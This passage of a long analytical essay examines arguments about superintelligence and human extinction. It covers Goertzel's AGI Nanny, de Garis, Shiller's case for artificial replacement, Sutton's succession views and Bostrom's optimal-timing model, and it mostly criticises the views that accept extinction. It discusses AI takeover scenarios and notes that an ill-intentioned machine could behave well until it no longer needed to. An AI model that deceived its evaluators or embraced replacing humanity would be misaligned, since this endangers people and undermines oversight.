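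In 2010 he thought that any permanent guarantee of human welfare would be "bloody hard to come by", although he was more hopeful about a gradual, peaceful ascent for people who want to enlarge their minds. In 2004 he had already asked how builders should deal with the public if no guarantee is possible. They could lie, go ahead against most people's wishes, or try to persuade people that the rewards justify the risk. He chose persuasion because it is the only option that respects choice, and he was optimistic that it would work because people have eventually accepted nearly every new technology.

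### The AI nanny

Goertzel later proposed a temporary version of the steward, which he called an "AGI Nanny". *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), a long reply to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, sums up the proposal. The Nanny would protect humanity from its own technology for a while, as increasingly advanced AGI emerged at a measured pace. Goertzel concedes that this would be "a kind of 'police state'", but says its compassionate ethics and lack of material scarcity would make it unlike any in history. He thinks his argument has fewer holes than Bostrom's, but doesn't regard it as conclusive.

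The main objection is that the nanny must itself be safe before it can make anything else safe. It would have to be clever enough to outwit people trying to evade it, powerful enough to police every laboratory on Earth, and willing to give up that power when the time came. Anyone who knew how to build such a machine would already have solved much of the problem that the nanny is supposed to give people time to solve. Goertzel's best answer is that a machine designed to stay the same is easier to get right than one that keeps improving itself, which may well be true. But a nanny with the wrong goals could do permanent harm without improving itself at all, and a design that kept it the same would also preserve its mistakes.

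Politics makes this worse, as Goertzel recognised in 2004, because the most likely builder of a steward is a power bloc that wants it for its own purposes. He thought this could be avoided only if world politics became more rational or if a fairly small group with good intentions built the steward, perhaps a team of scientists or a group within the United Nations. By 2015 he was criticising Bostrom for considering something very similar, a tightly controlled international project that might employ only a few scientists. Goertzel quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who calls such a scheme "the highway to tyranny" and asks who would control the few, a question that applies equally to the nanny.

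Goertzel suggests that a nanny might emerge more or less by itself, from networks that let ordinary people use AI to watch one another and the authorities. A small group would then not have to design it, but nobody would be there to make sure that its ethics were compassionate. More recently, he has emphasised speed. Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* presents him as arguing for "decentralized acceleration", but a nanny would have to restrain the same builders that this approach would speed up.

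### How likely Goertzel thinks extinction is

In the 2015 reply, Goertzel breaks the case for fearing superintelligence into six steps, which he attributes to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He tends to agree that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, that its course will be very hard to predict, and that an AGI free to modify itself will probably stop pursuing its original goals. He partly agrees that its new goals will have little in common with human values. He mostly rejects the last step, that this would quite likely end the human race.

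He puts the odds that advanced AGI will kill everyone at "not that high", and the odds that it will save people from terrorists with other advanced weapons at "pretty high". His main objection to the pessimists is that they treat what is possible as probable. He accepts that most of the minds that could exist might well be indifferent to humans, but argues that engineers will design, teach and live alongside the one they build rather than choose it at random, and that its upbringing will shape it.

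This is a good reply to anyone who argues from what a random mind would do, but it fits badly with Goertzel's acceptance that the machine will probably abandon its original goals. If it does, a careful upbringing may not determine its later goals. For the risk of extinction to be low, those goals must still be at least tolerant of people, and Goertzel admits that he has mainly intuition to support this. He says he can't prove that pursuing AGI will do more good than harm, and he thinks nobody can prove the opposite. He also says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have no rational basis for estimating the odds of disaster, but then his own estimate of "not that high" has little basis either.

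Goertzel's explanation of why people disagree is more convincing. A person may care mainly about family and friends, about humanity, or about what he calls Cosmist goals, the spread of life, joy and discovery through the universe. What people recommend also depends on how much power they are assumed to have. Goertzel thinks that if an imaginary ruler could direct the whole human race and cared about its future, slower technological development overall would probably be best. He similarly says in the *Manifesto* that a peaceful, well-organised world with a benevolent committee in charge of technology would almost surely handle it very differently.

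Goertzel wants to go faster because no such committee exists. Many groups are working on superintelligence, some of them for armies, and he would rather that people with kinder aims built it first. His disagreement with those who would slow down is more about politics than about the danger. If governments could agree to wait and enforce the agreement, he would lose his main reason for hurrying.

Goertzel and de Garis both think that matter can support far greater intelligence than the human brain's, and that anyone who expects AGI to end up only modestly smarter than humans has missed the point. But in 2015 Goertzel still did not share de Garis's political forecasts.

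### Becoming the machines

Cyborgs have a different answer to the danger of a separate superintelligence. They want to become superintelligent themselves and experience the growth in intelligence firsthand. De Garis reports in the 2008 paper that some of them argue this would also prevent the war, because nobody would remain a Terran.

De Garis calls the idea naive because it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. He thinks small differences in timing would matter because the grain of sugar in his story of the mother and her baby has more potential computing capacity than the human brain "by a factor of trillions". In an interview with Vice, he used a grain of sand instead and put the factor at "a billion or something".

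He doesn't show his calculation, but his figures for artilects are enough to reconstruct it. A grain of sugar weighs roughly half a milligram and contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ atoms. If they switch as fast as the atoms of his hand-held artilect, the grain performs 4 × 10³⁴ operations a second. That is 4 × 10¹⁸, or four million trillion, times his figure for the brain, so "trillions" is a low estimate.

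Heat is the obvious problem with putting this into a baby's head. Physics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit at body temperature. An ordinary computer that erased a bit with each operation would, at the grain's speed, give off over 10¹⁴ watts, several times the power that all of humanity uses. De Garis knows that heat would destroy such circuits, and relies on "reversible" computing, which avoids erasing bits. But his conclusion doesn't depend on reversible computing. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which within the same limit would in principle allow almost 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, still hundreds of thousands of times his figure for the brain. Physics therefore seems to leave room for much greater intelligence, though whether anyone can turn that capacity into intelligence is a separate question.

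So people who upgraded early could end up far ahead of people who waited, but the two groups wouldn't necessarily have to fight. Unequal people can live in peace if the weaker have some assurance that the stronger won't harm them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest have not launched a desperate attack to escape the danger. A Cyborg a million times more capable than its neighbours would be a greater worry than a nuclear power, and assurance would be harder to get. Even so, de Garis needs to show that such assurance is impossible, and the fact that some people will upgrade before others doesn't show this.

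Still, his reply exposes a weakness in the Cyborg option. Merging with machines is reassuring if it happens slowly. Goertzel reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil likes to say a machine takeover would feel quite different if humans were becoming the machines, gradually enough to feel like a new kind of humanity. But nothing about the technology makes people take it slowly. One person could add a tiny component each decade while another added the whole grain in an afternoon. Somebody would have to enforce a slow pace, through a ban on large upgrades, a steward, or some other authority able to monitor what people add to their brains.

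Goertzel himself had noticed another problem in 2004, when he wrote that improvements to human brains would be very hard to spread through the population because so many people think them a bad idea. A small group, by contrast, could build AGI and change the world even if most people were confused by it or hostile to it. A separate superintelligence could therefore arrive long before most people had merged with machines.

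De Garis also doubts that a human-machine hybrid could remain a mixture of the two. As Goertzel presents the argument, either the owners hold back the machine part to keep it in balance with the human part, or the machine part grows until the human share of the thinking is trivial. Goertzel grants that the argument has some merit but answers that humans haven't made ants or bacteria obsolete, so superhuman AGI needn't make humans obsolete either. He adds that early hybrids may have some influence on how superintelligence begins, even if they are soon surpassed.

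Ants are a risky example because Goertzel also uses them, in the same article, to explain the fear of extinction. He compares humans to ants on a building site, whose nests the builders destroy without a thought, and credits the comparison to de Garis. Ants are doing very well as a species even though construction kills individual ants, so the comparison can't be used to predict which would be true of people.

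### The proactionary principle

Some transhumanists reject the assumption that builders must justify themselves first. Max More, whom Goertzel describes as arguably the founding philosopher of transhumanism, turned this view into the proactionary principle in 2005. He starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. In the wording Goertzel quotes, anyone who wants to restrict that freedom should judge risks and opportunities by the available science, not by popular perception, and count the costs of the restriction, including lost opportunities. Any measure should be proportionate to the probability and size of the effects and have a high expected value.

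More differs from precautionary thinkers mainly because he insists on counting forgone opportunities. Suppose a regulator can delay a new drug by a year to rule out a one in a hundred chance that it will kill 10,000 people, but 500 patients will die without it in the meantime. The delay prevents 100 deaths on average and leads to 500. A cautious regulator may still prefer it, because deaths from a drug the regulator approved cause a scandal and deaths from waiting usually don't. Under More's principle, both kinds of death count as harms, so the regulator should not delay the drug.

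The same arithmetic doesn't automatically favour building superintelligence. A one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people means an average of eight million deaths, not counting future generations. More's principle calls for measures proportionate to that risk. These could be severe, depending on how many of the roughly 60 million people who die each year superintelligence might save, and how soon. Goertzel acknowledges that Bostrom could use the principle to argue that extreme measures are worthwhile even if the probability is not very high, because the possible impact is so great.

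The principle also needs numbers that nobody has. It calls for decisions based on the available science, but by Goertzel's own account no science yet gives the odds that AGI will be massively destructive. Without those odds, nobody can calculate an expected value, so the decision may depend on the default. Max More would protect the freedom to experiment until somebody shows that restricting it would do more good than harm, while a precautionary regulator would protect the public by restricting the experiment until it is shown to be safe.

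Goertzel defends More's default with a joke about "Joe Caveman", who warns his friends that farming could kill everybody and that they should play it safe. He says humanity didn't rise above the apes by being precautionary. This is true, but farming began in scattered places, and when one village's crops failed, the rest of the species survived. Others could see what had gone wrong and plant something else. The freedom to experiment has served people well largely because they usually survived their failed experiments, and nobody would survive one that caused extinction.

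Yudkowsky became cautious about superintelligence but still wanted it. As Goertzel retells it, Yudkowsky had long known in an abstract way that his work on AGI might do harm, then one day grasped that it could kill every human being. He resolved not to build an AGI, or even outline a detailed design, until he was fully convinced that he could prevent this. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, he and More were both active on the Extropians mailing list, which Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes as the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. Mindplex reported in January 2026 that the two had met online with fellow list members Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More to debate what AI will bring.

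## The view that machine successors could make human extinction acceptable

More and Yudkowsky disagree about how cautious to be, but both want humanity to survive. Some other writers think that machines could replace humanity with little loss, or even that this would be an improvement. They still use an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which describes intelligent machines as our offspring because they will inherit human culture much as ordinary children inherit genes. Moravec predicted that people would live off the machines' work for a while and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a passage in which he says that our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves".

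Moravec expects little to be lost if machines replace us, because they will be able to remember almost everything about us, perhaps even how individual minds worked. Whether that is consoling depends on what a person is. Moravec thinks a person is a pattern that could run on a computer as well as in a brain, so a complete enough record might let the dead live on. Someone who thinks a person is a living body will conclude that eight billion people have died, however good the record is.

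### Offspring, descendants and heirs

Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025, argues that a handover from humans to machines is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year, he said that no government or organisation can decide for everyone how to run the world. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and to continue past the human level, and he thinks the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

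Sutton uses "succession" to mean that AIs, or AI-enhanced people, will end up in charge. The argument doesn't predict extinction, because humans could lose control of the world and still live in it. Its last step isn't certain either. Intelligence helps people get power, but so do money, armies and votes, and physicists, for example, rarely run countries. An intelligence gap as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees would probably matter more than the differences among people.

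Like de Garis's "passive" arguments, this argument shows at most that the machines will be hard to stop, not that anyone should welcome them. Sutton grants that some successions would be better than others, but he wants people to think positively about the change. He sees designed intelligence as the latest great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urges people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

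Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to be proud of these machine offspring or horrified by them. Patel answered that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though the Nazis were human too. Sutton didn't really dispute this. He said that people should avoid feeling entitled to the future just because they were here first, and that any change should be voluntary, which would rule out exterminating anyone.

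Sutton has been less reassuring elsewhere. In an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, David A. Price called him and others "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. In the part of the essay that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces, Sutton asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. Most parents wouldn't, but a badly behaved child can't overpower everyone else on Earth, and police and courts can deal with one who grows up to be dangerous. Price also asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton began his reply by saying that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That may be true, but murder would be wrong even if human DNA weren't sacred.

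The economist Robin Hanson says that AIs are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he counts any later thing as a descendant if it resembles an earlier thing that helped cause it, with or without DNA. A novel can be its author's descendant, and a pebble can be the descendant of whoever kicked it, though not a very valuable one. Hanson thinks that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, and that AIs deserve indulgence because they inherit so much of our culture. This argument has the same weakness as de Garis's appeal to human nature. Also, one of Hanson's own tests of which descendants to indulge is how little they hurt the others, and a machine that killed everybody's children would fail it badly.

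Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about the future of intelligence, uses the term "worthy successor" for a machine intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

Not everyone who talks about machine successors wants humans gone. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace our species. He may have, but he didn't say in the post what should happen to humans. Others are resigned to machine rule. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts being told by an employee of a large AI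 lab that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", only the one left after superintelligence, and better than everyone dying.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller does argue for replacement, and more carefully than anyone else in this group. The argument of Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes roughly like this:

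1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
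4. The land, energy and effort that sustain human lives could sustain better artificial lives more efficiently.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to people already alive would be low.
6. So once such creatures are possible, people should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to them.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and argues for the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Suppose people today enrich themselves by heating the planet. Their choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from the heat in two hundred years will owe their existence to it. If their lives are still worth living, the choice hasn't made any of them worse off, yet most people think it is wrong. Since it harms no particular person, the wrong must lie in picking a worse future over a better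 one. Shiller argues that there must then be a similar reason to pick a much better future over an ordinary one when the sacrifice is small.

He adds that almost any large policy will have both good and bad effects on the far future. If only the bad ones counted, people could hardly do anything. To let the good effects balance the bad, they must give some weight to making future lives better.

This is persuasive, but Shiller needs more than *some* weight. A person could think it far more important to avoid creating miserable lives than to create blissful ones, and still count benefits when judging a policy. Leaving a better world to whoever comes next also differs from choosing to be succeeded by someone else's idea of a better creature. Shiller relies here on Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. If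 a couple learned that a stranger's embryo would grow up happier than any child of their own, few people would say they ought to have the stranger's child instead.

The fourth premise has a different problem, which can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose Earth can support either ten billion people, each with a welfare of 60 on some scale, or a hundred billion machines, each with a welfare of 90. With machines alone, the total is 9 trillion. If a hundred million people stay and use 1% of the resources, the total is about 8.92 trillion, less than 1% lower. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from having many machines, and keeping some people barely reduces it. Shiller more or less accepts this. Replying to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, he allows that a token number could remain in small communities, in which case humans would not be extinct.

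If the machines can leave Earth, as de Garis expects, they would give up much less by letting humans survive. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that wanted energy could leave the whole planet to humans and still have access to almost all of that light.

Danaher also sees something to gain from artificial children, arguing in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that they could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. That is a reason to have artificial offspring as well as human ones, not instead of them.

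Shiller accepts human extinction only if it isn't forced on people against their wishes, and he isn't asking anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would end because people had artificial children instead of natural ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. He would not bar anyone from having children. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he doesn't claim it is a duty.

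With those limits, extinction probably wouldn't happen. Suppose 99% of people stop having children and the remaining 1%, about 80 million, have three surviving children per couple. If their descendants do the same, each generation is one and a half times as large as the last, and after twelve generations there are over ten billion people. Voluntary extinction would require nearly everyone to stop having children, and some people always want them. Anyone determined to bring about extinction would therefore have to use the force that Shiller forbids.

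Shiller says people may read the paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion discredits its own assumptions. He also thinks it about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth, to end the suffering in nature and free still more resources. Readers who find this appalling have a reason to re-examine the premises.

Shiller's argument is almost useless to de Garis. It assumes that people can give their creations whatever minds they wish, whereas de Garis says nobody can predict what an artilect will be like. If people have that control, they can build machines that won't hurt anyone and don't need to accept a risk of extermination, but if they lack it, nobody can promise the excellent lives that are supposed to justify replacement.

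### Replacement without killing, and the risk of killing

People who talk about succession may mean that replacing humanity would be no loss, that replacement is permissible if nobody is killed, or that a good successor is worth a chance of violent extinction. These claims are easy to confuse.

In about 120 years, nearly everyone now alive will be dead and other people will have taken their place. Hardly anyone thinks these new people will make the world worse, and their parents do nothing wrong by having them. But it would be monstrous to kill the people alive now to bring in the next generation sooner, even if that generation were sure to be kinder and smarter.

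Moravec says replacement would be little loss. Shiller says it would be a gain and that people may bring it about peacefully. A person can agree with both and still refuse to run even a small risk of killing eight billion people. To accept that risk, they would have to believe that the successors' lives can outweigh the deaths, as de Garis's weighting of one artilect at 10²⁴ humans implies, and explain why the people at risk get no say.

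The fact that humans behave badly does not make their extinction acceptable. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, an essay in Philosophy Now, Eric Dietrich blames evolved psychology for much of the abuse and discrimination that people inflict on one another, and doubts that education will cure it. Shiller has similar complaints. But hospitals treat cruel patients, and nobody thinks a kinder person on the waiting list is entitled to have them killed.

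Even someone who would make the trade should discount it heavily, because a machine that has just killed everyone is probably not a worthy one. Suppose half of the machines that people might build would be worthy. A worthy machine has a 1% chance of killing everyone, perhaps in a war it tried to avoid, and an unworthy one has a 50% chance. If everyone does die, the chance that the machine left behind is worthy is

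(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02.

In a made-up example, the chance that the machines are worthy successors is one in two before anybody knows how things will turn out, and about one in fifty after the machines massacre people. The chance must fall whenever worthy machines are less likely than unworthy ones to kill people. So the idea that something better will carry on is least believable after a massacre, which is when people most need it.

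### Checking whether a successor is worthy

Faggella mainly asks that a worthy successor be conscious and that it keep developing new powers and new kinds of value, which he calls "potentia". Shiller and Sutton would add that people alive at the time shouldn't suffer because of the succession. All three conditions are sensible, but somebody would have to check that a successor met them before handing over the world, since there might be nobody left to correct a mistake.

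Faggella titled his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. The condition matters because, if the machines feel nothing, Earth could be full of brilliant engineering with nobody to enjoy it. Replacing humanity would then destroy everything of value while appearing to increase it.

No test for consciousness is generally accepted. A machine can describe pain well because it has learned how people describe it. Shiller argues that artificial neurons could do the same work as natural ones, so a machine that combined them in the right way would act like us and probably feel as we do. This argument is strongest for a close copy of a brain. It is much weaker for a machine built very differently, as a mind a trillion times faster than a human one presumably would be. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to think that we can never know whether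 we have created artificial minds, but objects that this doesn't answer the moral question. He is right, but the uncertainty does settle the practical question for now, because nobody should give up the only minds we are sure of for others that may not exist.

Growth in value is even harder to check in advance, because one would have to predict how the machine will develop and decide what counts as value. Complexity is a poor measure because by a standard definition, the length of the shortest program that can reproduce a thing, random noise is about as complex as anything can be. Power is also a poor measure. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) describes a view he used to hold and still finds compelling in parts. He says there is no scientific or engineering reason why humans must always be superior to machines. That seems right, but a machine could surpass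 us at everything and use its abilities only to make more copies of itself, which hardly anyone would call a worthy use of the galaxy.

Good treatment of people is the easiest of the three to observe, at least for a while. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event where Sutton suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, and said that people and machines could live together peacefully without sharing all their goals. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google added that the historical record contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The case of Steller's sea cow seems to contradict this. European explorers first described this slow marine mammal in 1741, and hunters had wiped it out by about 1768. They killed the sea cows for food because they were easy to catch, without intending to exterminate them.

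People could watch how a machine behaves when it has little power, then give it slightly more and watch again. A machine with bad intentions would have good reason to behave well until it no longer needed to, so a good record wouldn't prove much by itself. Decades of good behaviour, together with some way of inspecting the machine's aims, would be better evidence than a few months of tests. Anyone who sincerely wants a worthy successor therefore has as much reason as a Cosmist to go slowly.

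### Better by whose standard?

Calling a successor better requires a standard. Shiller uses well-being, Faggella uses potentia, and Sutton invites people to take "the point of view of the universe". The universe doesn't have a point of view, so in practice this means the point of view of someone who finds designed intelligence exciting. Many people do find it exciting, but others don't have to conclude from this that their own lives matter less.

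Shiller suspects that this kind of resistance is prejudice. He says that attachment to one's own species resembles the attachments that make people favour their own sex or race. Some attachments are prejudices, but not all are. A mother who wouldn't exchange her son for a happier and more talented boy isn't biased against the other boy, and she can admit that he is more talented. Bernard Williams and other humanists have written a good deal about whether loyalty to humanity is more like her love or more like racism, but her case is enough to show that a better being shouldn't always replace a worse one.

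The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has more sympathy with Hanson than most people who worry about AI do. In a 2024 series of essays, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he considers Hanson's complaint that people fear AIs for being different. He points out that if any difference in values becomes disastrous once a mind is powerful enough, people should also fear one another and their own distant descendants. Trying to control the whole future for the sake of one's own values also starts to resemble what people fear the machines would do.

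But Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should stand aside. A common example in these discussions is a machine that wants only paperclips and takes everyone's atoms to make them. Carlsmith thinks much of what is wrong with this machine is that it kills people and takes what belongs to them, and that its taste for paperclips matters less. Neighbours with very odd tastes can share a world if they respect each other's boundaries. He thinks people should show AIs this respect, and gentleness too, since AIs may matter morally. He also recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent many summers among Alaska's grizzly bears and was eaten by one, as an example of how someone can love another creature and still be wrong about what it will do.

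In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026), a philosopher and longtime critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, argues that the label "AI successionism" is too narrow. It covers only those who would hand the world to separate machines. Many others reject that idea but still want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species. They want to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres calls this outlook pro-extinctionist as well.

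Torres is right that a person can oppose AI successors and still be planning a world without ordinary humans. People who don't want to upload have little reason to care whether the beings that displace them began as software or as humans. But the word "extinctionist" covers both someone who wants to upload her own mind and leave her neighbours alone and someone who would let machines kill them all. The important difference is whether people who decline to upload can go on living as they are, with land, children and some protection from everyone else. Advocates of uploading who guarantee this are not proposing extinction. Without that guarantee, they face the same objection as de Garis.

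Some opponents of replacement accept a machine successor as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, they think humanoid robots might preserve that value and pass it on. *Why I am not a successionist* similarly accepts trying to build a worthy successor if extinction is nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing one because it would be "better". The essay imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Most people would feel that something had gone wrong for the chimpanzees, however nice the llamas were. If a disease were about to kill the last chimpanzee, it would be fine for the llamas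 to take over, but that would give no one a reason to spread the disease.

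## Accepting risk for the sake of people alive today

De Garis would risk human extinction for the sake of artilects, and Shiller would replace humanity for the sake of happier successors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that taking the risk could benefit the people who would bear it, because superintelligence might stop them from dying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much extinction risk people alive today should accept if they want long, good lives, and finds that it is often a lot.

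Bostrom's working paper came out in February 2026, and that month Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced its abstract for the blog's many economics readers. The paper surprised people who knew his earlier work, because he had long been a leading advocate of reducing the risk of extinction. He still holds his earlier view of the danger, but here he asks what follows from a person-affecting view, which in this paper means counting only people alive today.

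### Surgery or roulette

Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author argued in 2023 that it is riskier than the game. A person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, but Bostrom objects that humanity isn't safe if it refuses to build superintelligence, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades. He responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, by saying that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

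He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation is much more dangerous than any one of those days, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. A sensible patient weighs the danger of the operation against the danger of going without it, and asks whether a better surgeon will be available soon.

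In this comparison, superintelligence is the operation because Bostrom thinks it could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, for instance by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's destroys. It could also help people avoid wars and counter engineered diseases. Bostrom's argument centres on the background risk, which de Garis never estimated.

The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that refusing does no harm. But the heart patient has months to live, while the average person has about forty years. A closer comparison would be a healthy thirty-year-old who can have an operation today that will either prevent old age or kill him. He might well ask the surgeon to practise for another ten years first. The patient's family would also survive a failed operation, whereas a failure with superintelligence could kill everyone at once. The two slogans about everyone dying obscure the same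 difference, because people who die one after another can leave children behind. Bostrom knows this, and leaves the interests of future generations for another paper.

### When launching raises life expectancy

Bostrom starts with a model that has only de Garis's two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30).

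He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If the yearly chance of death never changes, the average remaining life is one divided by that chance, which here is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. People would still die, mostly in accidents, but not of old age.

Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people 1,400 more years with probability 1 − *x* and nothing otherwise, so it raises their life expectancy if

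(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40, that is, if *x* < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence had a 97% chance of killing everyone at once, people would still have 42 years left to live on average, slightly more than without it.

The general version allows life to get better as well as longer:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, while *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The formula compares *q*₀/*m*₀, the quality-adjusted years people can expect without a launch, with (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁, the quality-adjusted years they can expect with one. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%, and if it is ten times as good, the limit rises to 99.7%.

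If the benefit is smaller, the limit on acceptable risk is much lower. Suppose superintelligence doesn't cure ageing and only extends people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. Launching then raises life expectancy only if (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so the risk must be below one third. Doubling the quality of life as well would raise this limit to two thirds.

De Garis's weighting of one artilect at 10²⁴ people also lets an enormous benefit outweigh almost any risk. The benefit Bostrom describes is much easier to defend, because it is 35 times what people already have, rather than a trillion trillion times, and it goes to the people who take the risk. But the 97% figure comes entirely from dividing 40 by 1,400, so it doesn't measure how dangerous superintelligence is.

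### How long to wait

Bostrom then considers when to launch superintelligence, not just whether to. Researchers could make it safer during a delay, but some people alive today would die in the meantime. So he asks how long the extra safety is worth waiting for.

A case simpler than Bostrom's full model illustrates how this works. Let *m* be the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, *p* the present chance that a launch kills everyone, and *r* the proportional rate at which research reduces that chance. The case leaves out any value in the years spent waiting, so people care only about whether they reach the long life after the launch.

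During a short wait, a fraction *m* of people die who would have survived a launch with probability 1 − *p*. The cost of waiting is therefore *m*(1 − *p*) a year. The benefit is *rp*, the amount by which the risk falls. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit is greater, and the time to launch is when the two are equal:

*rp* = *m*(1 − *p*), that is, *p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*).

If people's annual death rate *m* is 2.5%, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years, and the risk from launching falls at a rate *r* of 10% a year, they should launch when that risk reaches 0.025/0.125, or 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, this takes ln(0.5/0.2)/0.1 years, or about nine.

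The full model in Bostrom's Appendix A also counts the years people live while waiting, which changes the threshold slightly to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). With the same numbers, the threshold is 19.4% and the wait is nine and a half years. His table has 9.4 years because he defines 10% progress as a 10% fall over each full year, which is slightly faster. In every version, people who follow the advice launch with nearly a one in five chance of killing everybody.

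In the model, launching at once is usually best when the risk starts low. When it starts higher, the best wait depends on the speed of safety research, but faster research doesn't always mean a shorter wait. Suppose the risk starts at 80%. If research cuts it by 90% a year, the best wait is under two years, because the risk falls so quickly. If research cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is about 14 years. If research cuts it by only 0.1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because people would die long before waiting made much difference. Never launching is best only when launching would mean almost certain death and research makes no progress at all. The table wrongly gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year. A reader who rebuilt the model found that the wait should be 31.4 years, as reported in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,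 and the formula confirms this.

A bigger problem is that Bostrom overstates how deadly waiting is. He gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths next year in a population of eight billion. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The 2.5% rate gives the right average lifespan, but it places deaths much too early, because most people are young and unlikely to die soon. This matters because in his model anyone who survives until a successful launch gets 1,400 years, whatever their age.

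With a death rate of 0.8%, the threshold in the simplified case falls from 20% to about 7%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from nine years to about nineteen. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the wait should be somewhat shorter than nineteen years, but still much longer than nine.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of death

Bostrom adds three complications one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. The table shows how each addition changes the best length of time to wait for four combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress.

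| What the model counts | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| Also 3% yearly discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Also a doubled quality of life | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now | 27.1 years |
| Also moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

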